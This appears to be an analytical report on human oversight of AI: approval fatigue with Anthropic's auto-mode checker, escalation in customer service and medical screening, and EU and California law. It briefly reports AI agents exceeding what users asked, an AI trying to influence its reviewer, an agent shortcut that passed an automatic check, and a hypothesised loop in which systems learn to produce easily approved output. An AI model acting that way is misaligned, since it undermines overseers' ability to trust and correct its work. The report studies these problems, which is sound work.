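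Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and it has a commercial interest in customers letting its agents work longer without interruption. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own code, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been quicker to click through them from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole fall from 17% to 5%. Even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, though, they would still approve about 59% of them.

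Programmers' own accounts are consistent with this. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners describe giving up on reviewing permission requests because of time pressure, fatigue and too much information. A long run of approvals may therefore show only that someone wanted to get on with the job, so it is a poor basis for granting the agent wider permissions. Yet Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point done so by switching the prompts off or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands.

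*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than other users, but also interrupt the agent more often. Instead of reviewing each action, they seem to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Even people who look at every case tend to miss things that rarely appear. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport security staff show the same effect.

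Missing rare targets is partly reasonable, since someone who hardly ever sees a target has good grounds to doubt a faint one, but attention seems to matter more. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They conclude that people miss the rare ones mainly because their minds wander.

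Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, so rarity probably contributed to their result, but it is unlikely to be the full explanation. Wolfe's participants only had to search, and they still found 70% of the rarest targets. But conditions at work can be much worse than in a laboratory, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners.

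The effect is a particular problem for random audits. In the first worked example, 48% of escalated answers were wrong, compared with 3.6% of the others. An expert who is reliable on escalated cases may therefore miss a much larger share of the errors in an audit. An audit of 90 non-escalated answers would contain about 3.2 errors. If experts missed 30% of them, they would find about 2.2, and the operator would estimate the error rate at 2.5% instead of 3.6%. As the AI improves, its errors become rarer and reviewers are likely to miss a larger share of them.

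Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to reduce the effect, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets. It used short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also caused more false alarms. An operator could do something similar by starting each audit session with cases whose correct answers are known, including many the AI got wrong, and telling the expert which errors she missed.

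The operator could also plant known errors in the rest of the session, as when estimating an expert's error rate, and adjust the audit's result for the share that experts miss. If experts caught only 70% of the planted errors, the 2.5% above would become 3.6%. The adjustment works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

### Handing the checking to another AI

Boredom doesn't affect an automated checker, and auto mode's block rate stayed level however long the session lasted. Adding Anthropic's testers would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they refused just six that the checker allowed.

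The commands in that study were obviously dangerous, but the danger in real ones is often less clear. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version of the checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not give permission to overwrite the project's history.

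An attentive user should be better than the checker at catching this kind of error, because she knows what she meant by her request. Anthropic acknowledges this and says the checker is not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and might have given the agent different kinds of work in each mode, and because an AI model graded the harm.

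Auto mode effectively escalates selected actions instead of requiring the user to approve every one. When the checker blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous. The earlier version of the checker also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, so it would stop about 83 dangerous actions and 400 harmless ones. About one in six of the actions sent to a human reviewer would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 if she reviewed everything, so she would have much more reason to read each prompt. The other 17 dangerous actions would go ahead as missed escalations.

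An AI may also try to influence its reviewer, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026. Anthropic guards against this by hiding the agent's messages from the checker, which sees only the user's requests and the agent's actions. A human reviewer usually reads the agent's explanation as well, and a persuasive explanation could lead them to approve an action they would otherwise have refused.

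### Do experts lose their skill?

Checking an AI's work takes much the same skill as doing the work. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If people lose their skills because an AI does most of the work, they will also become worse at catching its errors. Mitchell and colleagues trace this worry to Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

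The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI for some examinations. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall.

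A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies from 2021 to 2025. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

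Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients at the time, while the Norwegian ones had stopped altogether. The decline may therefore be temporary and disappear once people no longer expect help. In that case it would have more to do with attention than with lost skill.

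The two studies also conflict less than they appear to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, a fall from 28% to about 23% is within the margin of error, and that would be nearly as large as the Polish fall. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, so a loss of skill limited to those would not have shown up. This matters because small growths accounted for much of what AI helped doctors find in one of the trials Sánchez reviews.

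The doctors in both studies still carried out every examination themselves, but experts in an escalation system may stop seeing routine cases. Whether that erodes their skill faster is unknown, but an operator can guard against it by having them answer some of the audited cases without seeing the AI's draft. This takes longer than confirming a draft, but it gives the experts regular practice on ordinary questions and lets the operator measure how accurate they are when the AI has not suggested an answer.

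## How has escalation worked in live services?

Unlike researchers in a laboratory, the operator of a live service usually doesn't know which of the AI's answers are wrong, so it has to rely on what it can count, such as customer ratings, repeat contacts or illnesses that appear later. The best evidence comes from two large randomised trials, one in online shopping and one in breast screening. There is less evidence on medical chatbots and on safety review at AI companies, where a mistake can do far more harm.

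### Taobao's customer service

Alibaba ran an experiment on Taobao in August 2024, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Wang and colleagues, one of whom works at Alibaba, published the results in May 2026. For the first two weeks, people handled every chat. From 15 August, 302 of the workers supervised an AI agent on standardised issues and handled their other chats themselves, while the remaining 345 worked without the AI.

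The analysis compares how the two groups' results changed between the first and second halves of the month, which removes the effect of any constant difference between the groups. Customers could rate a chat from one to five. A repeat contact means the customer came back about the same issue within seven days, which happened after 43% of all chats.

| Chats | Share of all chats | Length | Rating | Repeat contacts |
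|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 3% shorter | no significant change | no significant change |
| Eligible for the AI | 5.8% | 15% shorter | down 0.412 | no significant change |
| Not eligible | 94.2% | 2% shorter | up 0.091 | no significant change |

Overall, chats were 3.2% shorter and service quality did not measurably change. But customers whose issues were eligible for the AI were clearly less satisfied, and the AI may not have solved their problems as often. When Wang and colleagues reran the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 percentage points in repeat contacts on AI-eligible chats.

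### What happened after each kind of handover

Two software monitors checked the AI's chats, one for signs of frustration in the customer's language and the other for requests that had moved beyond what the AI could handle.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of each kind of handover by pairing 11,069 supervised chats with similar chats that workers had handled without the AI. They measured length on a logarithmic scale and reported the coefficients as percentages. This is misleading for large changes, so the table also gives the converted figures.

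| What happened | Share | Length, as published | Length, converted | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated a technical problem | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Software escalated a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | −0.928 | +6.0 points |
| Worker stepped in | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −0.524 | −3.2 points |
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | −0.858 | no clear change |

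Technical escalations worked well. Customers waited longer but ended up about as satisfied as those who dealt with a person throughout. Escalations prompted by customer frustration went badly on every measure.

Takeovers that workers began themselves had better results than those triggered by frustration, but the evidence is stronger for repeat contacts than for ratings. The 9-point difference in repeat contacts is much too large to be chance. The 0.4-point difference in ratings could be chance, since its margin of error is about 0.5. The margin is that wide because only 17% of customers leave a rating, so each comparison uses fewer than 450 ratings.

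Chats that the AI finished alone account for about two-thirds of the fall in ratings, and chats escalated for frustration account for less than a fifth. These estimates come from multiplying the rating change for each type of chat by its share of all chats, which gives a total fall of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.41 measured in the main analysis. Even if workers had prevented the entire fall in chats escalated for frustration, most of the overall fall would have remained.

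The AI finished its own chats in about half the usual time, and the customers were no more likely to come back with the same issue. Wang and colleagues conclude that these customers probably disliked how the AI communicated, since it seems to have solved their problems. Neither monitor would have detected a customer who was dissatisfied but stayed polite.

These comparisons depend on how well the chats were matched. The chats in each pair had the same kind of issue, similar customers and workers, and a similar tone and urgency in the first message. But the software escalated a chat for frustration only after it had gone wrong, while the matched chat may have gone well. Some of those customers would have become angry with a person too, so the figures for frustrated customers probably exaggerate the harm done by the AI. The figures for chats the AI finished alone should understate the harm,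 because the difficult chats had already gone to a worker. Ratings for the chats the AI finished alone still fell by 0.858, which makes this one of the more convincing results in the table.

### Late handovers and reduced effort

Escalations for frustration usually came late in the chat, after the customer's mood had worsened. Technical escalations and takeovers that workers started came much earlier, when customers were only moderately annoyed.

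Workers also seemed to put less effort into rescuing frustrated customers. They sent 8.9 messages on average after taking over, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation. They took the initiative, for example by explaining something unasked or following up, in 44% of these chats compared with 58%. They expressed about as much empathy as in other chats. (An AI model graded the transcripts, and it agreed with human annotators on more than 85% of a sample.)

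Wang and colleagues link this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they believe nothing they do will help. That is plausible, but workers had to follow the same standard procedures as the AI. If the AI had already tried the approved responses, a worker who arrived late may have had little left to offer. Pay is a less likely explanation because Alibaba paid workers the same way for every kind of AI-eligible chat.

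The experiment also can't separate the effect of a late handover from the effect of a difficult customer. Alibaba could have separated them by randomly varying the frustration monitor's sensitivity, so that similar chats reached workers at different times.

Alibaba developed the system in May 2024, more than two years ago, and a current model would probably reach its limits in fewer than 44% of the same chats. But a company with a better model might give it harder chats, which would raise the rate again. I expect the results on customers' moods to go out of date more slowly than those on the AI's abilities.

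### Should the same people supervise and serve?

Supervising the AI seems to have helped workers with the chats it couldn't take. They switched from these chats to other conversations slightly less often and spent about six seconds less away per chat, out of an average of 213 seconds. Customers rated these chats 0.091 points higher. Because they made up 94% of all chats, this small gain raised the overall average rating by about 0.086 points, while the drop in ratings on AI-eligible chats lowered it by only about 0.024.

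Pay may explain part of the gain. Workers earned a quality bonus on the chats they handled in full but apparently not on AI-eligible ones, so they had a reason to focus on the chats that earned the bonus.

A company could instead have some workers only supervise the AI. Wang and colleagues expect that these specialists would notice problems sooner and step in more readily. But the specialists would also spend their shifts with customers the AI had already annoyed, and could gradually lose touch with ordinary service work. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that such workers would need additional training, incentives and recognition.

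The experiment tested only the mixed role, so the advantages of specialists are a prediction. Unless specialists had time to read chats that looked fine, they would do little for the largest group of dissatisfied customers, those whose chats never triggered an alert.

### A score that decides how many radiologists look

Escalation works differently in breast screening, where a radiologist reads every scan and the AI only helps decide whether a second radiologist should read it too. The Swedish MASAI trial, described earlier, randomly assigned 105,934 women screened between April 2021 and December 2022 to either standard reading by two radiologists or reading with AI support.

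The software gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. Scans with a score of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a 10 went to two, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

The 44% cut in reading work means scans got an average of about 1.12 readings with the AI instead of two, so roughly 12% of scans got a second reader.

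The rise in detected cancers, from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, is not necessarily a benefit, because some tumours would never have caused harm. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round is due, or within two years. These include cancers that screening missed.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if its rate was no more than 20% higher than the standard method's. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method passed narrowly.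 The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, since the difference could be due to chance.

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Most of that rise comes from the extra detections, since sensitivity would still have been about 78% if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms.

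AI support found about 75 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. Many of the other 64 would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Results from later screening rounds would help to settle this.

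The AI score also misses cancers. In Norwegian screening data, the software version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% and left the second almost unchanged. One radiologist still reads each low-scoring scan, so a missed escalation here removes only the second check.

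The score also concentrates the cancers in the scans that two radiologists read. If the Norwegian 87% held in Sweden, about one in 20 of those scans would contain a detectable cancer, compared with about one in 1,000 of the others. Radiologists therefore have good reason to look hard at scans scored 10, but the cancers in the other scans become rare targets, which people tend to miss. MASAI tested the score and the marks on the scans together, so its results don't separate their effects.

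### Prescription renewals in Utah

Medical services built on language models have been studied much less. Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs through a chatbot from Doctronic, for $4. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the chatbot asks about the patient's medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It can then renew the prescription or transfer the patient to a doctor. In the pilot's first phase, a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request.

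Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Per 100 requests, this works out as follows:

| | Physicians agreed | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (72) | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| AI escalated (28) | 19.3 | 8.7 (too cautious) |

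Doctronic also reports a higher agreement rate of 97% on the recommended renewals, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians accepted it. But the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it.

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, given the overly cautious escalations. That may be reasonable for some drugs, but physicians thought 69% of the escalated requests did need a doctor, so escalating them as a group was clearly right. A needless escalation takes a few minutes, while wrongly renewing a heart drug could do much more harm.

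Later figures look less favourable. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) relays data obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and published by the broadcaster KUER. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made from January to September. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, they make up at least 2% of them, roughly in line with the remaining 3% in the five-month results. It isn't clear why the AI completed so few requests when it had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, but the 2,317 may include requests that patients abandoned.

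The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. Some of the drugs are safe only with regular blood tests, and public documents do not show that the system can see the results. Researchers wrote in JAMA Internal Medicine that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to patients' health records.

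Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension in April. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a good defence of the first phase, but the pilot is meant to move beyond it. Nonalgorithmic reports that, for each group of medicines, physicians check 250 renewals before the prescription goes out and another 1,000 afterwards, while Fierce Healthcare describes a second phase in which they check 10% of cases. Even if physicians found no errors in 250 reviews, the true error rate could still be 1.2%.

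Nobody has yet reported whether patients do better. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, according to its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Kenya of a tool that advises clinicians and leaves every decision to them. The trial included 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the uncertainty range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no sign of harm, and any benefit was probably modest.

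*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an earlier review of 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics, helps show why the benefit might be small. It found harmful AI recommendations in 115 cases, and more than half of them (67) appeared in the clinicians' final notes. In about 118 other cases, clinicians removed a risk that was in their own first notes after reviewing the AI's advice.

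Closer supervision is possible in a small study. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a physician watched live while 100 patients talked to AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot, and never had to stop a conversation for safety. With so few patients, the true rate of safety stops could still be as high as 3%. The study also excluded pregnant patients, emergencies and people whose main complaint was their mental health, and these groups are among the most likely to need a doctor quickly.

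### The Tumbler Ridge account

AI companies also use automated scans to find dangerous users, and their staff then decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. In June 2025, OpenAI's scans flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Police say that in February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school.

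The automated part of the process and the first handover both worked. According to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it. OpenAI's policy allowed reviewers to refer a user to the police if they found an imminent risk of serious physical harm. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company contacted the police only after the attack.

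The word "imminent" set a high threshold. A person who will attack in eight months may have no date or target yet, so a rule about imminent danger can exclude the cases that still leave plenty of time to intervene.

A lower threshold also has drawbacks. Suppose reviewers see 5,000 equally worrying accounts a year, and one of the users will attack someone. If the company refers them all, the police receive 4,999 reports about people who would not have attacked anyone, many of whom were writing fiction or venting. Each report exposes someone's private conversations, and the police need time to find the one about the future attacker. The real numbers are unknown, and so is whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented this attack.

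OpenAI has since lowered its threshold. It said in late February that its new policy would have sent the messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). Because the policy was written after the attack, its ability to catch that case is little evidence of how well it will sort others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, the province's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports.

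### What the successes had in common

MASAI and Taobao's technical escalations are the clearest successes among these cases. They differ from the others in several ways, but no study tested any of these differences separately.

The cancer screening and customer support services both had results that could be measured without asking the expert. Most missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, and a customer with an unsolved problem tends to come back. Doctronic's pilot has so far measured mainly whether doctors agree with the AI, which is a much weaker test. OpenAI's reviewers may have the least feedback, because they will rarely learn whether a user they did not report was dangerous unless a disaster follows.

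Experts also became involved early in MASAI and at Taobao. MASAI's software scored each scan before anyone made a decision about the patient, and Taobao's technical escalations reached workers before most customers had lost patience. Waymo's cars, by contrast, had already stopped at dark intersections when they had to wait for an answer.

Giving experts enough time is harder. MASAI dropped second readings for most scans and kept them for the few where they were most likely to help. Taobao workers typically had three chats open at once, which may be why they began only about 19% of the takeovers themselves. In the Kenyan records, clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases after seeing the AI's advice. Often there was probably nothing to change, but a busy clinic also makes it tempting to move on to the next patient.

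Finally, the expert needs the authority to do something useful. A radiologist who suspects cancer can call the patient back for more tests. A Taobao worker could take over the whole chat but still had to follow the standard procedures. Following them is usually enough to solve a technical problem, but much less often enough to satisfy a furious customer who wants an exception. At OpenAI, employees discussed calling the police, but their managers made the decision.

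## Who answers for the outcome when a person is in the loop?

Suppose a health insurer uses an AI system to assess requests for treatment. The system can approve requests on its own, but it sends every proposed denial to a claims assessor, who has two minutes per case and handles 240 cases in an eight-hour day. A doctor requests back surgery for a patient. The insurer covers the surgery only after physiotherapy has failed, and the AI proposes a denial because it finds no record of physiotherapy. The patient did have twelve weeks of it, but the clinic's letter was a scanned image that the software couldn't read. The assessor sees the summary "no physiotherapy on file" and approves the denial. She could have found the letter by reading the whole file, which takes about ten minutes.

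She made the final decision, but other people had relevant information and more power to prevent the error:

| | What they knew or could find out | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | The summary, and the letter if she read the file | This one decision |
| Insurer | The time limit, and how often appeals succeed | Staffing, targets and which cases she sees |
| Developer | That the software can't read some scans | The software and what the screen shows |
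| Patient and doctor | That the physiotherapy took place | Nothing until the denial arrived |

Reading every file would take 40 hours of work a day instead of eight, so the insurer would need five assessors rather than one. An on-screen warning that the software couldn't read two pages would cost almost nothing. The assessor was the last person who could have stopped this error, but the developer could have prevented it and many others like it more cheaply.

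### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and detect malfunctions;
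- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case;
- stop it safely.

A stricter rule applies to AI that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although other laws can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

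Article 14 mainly binds developers. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, so the assessor could still get only two minutes for each one, even with an override button and training on automation bias.

A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. It also finds the Act's requirement on awareness of this bias hard to enforce. An inspector can easily check that an assessor took a course, but not whether she was still alert at her 180th case of the day.

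These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, they were due to start on 2 August 2026 for AI used in areas such as employment, education and credit. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in the Official Journal of the European Union, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amendment attributes the changes to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

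A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The assessor's system may never be covered, because the Act's high-risk list includes AI that public bodies use to decide who gets healthcare benefits and AI that sets health insurance prices, but doesn't specifically mention private insurers' claims decisions.

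### When a human decision is really automated

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

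A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice considered a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the ruling was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22.

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the details secret and said its customers made the actual decisions.

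The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ couldn't have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank couldn't have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

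Under the ruling, a human decision at the end of a process does not necessarily take the earlier steps outside Article 22. The ruling does not specify how much a reviewer has to do, but guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The assessor probably has the authority, but two minutes with a summary probably isn't meaningful involvement. A court could reason from SCHUFA that the AI's recommendation is the real decision. However, the gap that worried the Court is smaller here because one company holds both the recommendation and the explanation. As with approval prompts, a high approval rate wouldn't establish whether her involvement is meaningful. How often she rejects denials known to be wrong would be better evidence.

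A European Commission proposal would turn Article 22's prohibition into a permission with conditions, according to EDRi (2026), a digital rights group. It would also let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could make the same decision. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among member states dropped this change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but the final text still has to be negotiated.

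### A professional who must decide

California has a more specific law, SB 1120, which since January 2025 has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that decision. Whoever decides must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

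If the assessor has no licence, the denial is plainly illegal. If she is a physician, its legality depends on whether reading one line about the patient's history counts as considering it. The California law sets no minimum review time, but it gives a patient's lawyer grounds to ask which documents she opened. Article 14 mainly concerns what the system allows an overseer to do, while the California law also covers what the overseer did.

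All of these laws put the main legal responsibility on organisations. The GDPR makes the company that controls the data responsible for compliance, the AI Act's penalties apply to developers and the organisations that use their systems, and California law places its duty on the insurer. Ordinary law usually has a similar effect, because the insurer owes the patient the cover in the policy and employers are generally liable for their employees' mistakes at work. Whether the insurer can recover money from the developer depends largely on their contract.

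But the insurer can pay for the surgery and still discipline the assessor. If she is a physician, she may also have to explain the denial to her licensing board. She can therefore take much of the blame even if she never has to pay the patient.

### What a responsible person adds

Regulators want a responsible person involved because it is hard to exercise rights against software. A patient can challenge an insurer's denial only if someone has the authority to reverse it. A person can also accept evidence the developer didn't plan for, and has to give reasons that a court can examine. If no person were required, the insurer could blame the software, and the developer could reply that it only made a recommendation, much as SCHUFA did.

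In the example, the patient can appeal and send in the letter, and another assessor can approve the surgery. But if 5% of the 240 daily denials were wrong and one in ten of the affected patients appealed, about 11 of the 12 wrong denials would stand. The appeal would also work just as well if the first assessor had never seen the case. The regulators' argument therefore supports well-staffed appeals more than it supports a two-minute check of every denial.

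The check is more useful if the assessor can realistically say no. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that rules should require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not just the presence of a reviewer. McClune's opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* (2026) complains that the systems penalise the person who overrides them. An assessor who reads every file finishes 48 cases a day instead of 240, so she will look like the worst on the team if the insurer judges her by volume.

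### Proof before deployment

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 human oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are unable to do what the policies require of them. He thinks such policies can make matters worse, because the promise of human review makes a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility when the system causes harm.

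Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

For the insurer, this would mean testing the assessors before launch. The insurer could mix 100 denials it knows to be wrong into a trial with the same two-minute limit. If the assessors caught 20 of them, their true catch rate would probably be between 12% and 28%, and the insurer could hardly call them a safeguard. The experiments on whether people catch an AI's errors suggest a poor result is quite likely.

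A good result might not last, because people in a short trial are fresh and may know that someone is testing them. The insurer would have to repeat the test with its ordinary staff on ordinary days. The existing process may also be worse than the one being tested. If assessors working without AI wrongly denied 8% of the same requests, blocking a system that wrongly denied 4% would harm patients, even if its human check were useless. The test should therefore compare the whole process with the one it would replace. Green's proposal also concerns government, and a private insurer has no voters to approve its plans, so a regulator would have to approve them.

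### Supporting the assessor

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of current AI agents weakens the people who oversee them, and that developers and employers must provide the support overseers need. They describe a possible feedback loop in which tired people approve more readily, training treats those approvals as success, and the system learns to produce output that is easy to approve. In the example, the system might write "no physiotherapy on file" instead of "no physiotherapy found; two pages unreadable", because assessors approve the shorter version faster. This prediction is plausible, but they did not measure the loop in a deployed system.

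Some of the many proposed measures prompt the overseer to think at the right moment, for example by asking what assumption an approval rests on. This could have helped the assessor, since the denial rested entirely on the assumption that the file was complete. Other measures change the job by adding breaks, rotation between tasks and practice without AI, and by removing targets that reward volume. Overseers would also be separated from anyone who benefits when the AI's output is accepted, which is difficult for an insurer that saves money on every denial.

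Employers could also monitor how well people review the system's work. If review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or if reviewers miss errors planted to test them, the reviewers may be paying less attention. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to satisfy the measure. For example, an assessor could keep each file open for the expected time without reading it.

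The list includes both weak and promising measures. One proposal is to have people record their own view before they see the AI's, but a similar step did not help in the heart-sound experiment. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several measures together, and note that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits still work when the overseer's judgement has declined. They also argue that better explanations would not be enough, because people rarely study them closely and they can be wrong. Extra time isn't a complete solution either, but the other measures would probably do little for an assessor who has only two minutes.

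### What the overseer has to see

Fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows how much an overseer may need to know. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, observed a team testing whether AI agents could do ordinary research tasks properly. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The team discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked.

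The lead researcher also described an error that can arise when an agent moves data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. Every label then shifts by one video frame and describes the wrong moment in the fly's movement, but the code still runs and the graph looks plausible.

An AI reviewing insurance claims might likewise be right for the wrong reason. For example, it might correctly deny a request without reading a letter that turns out to be irrelevant. An audit that checks only outcomes would count this as a success, but the same error could lead to a wrong denial if the next patient's letter matters.

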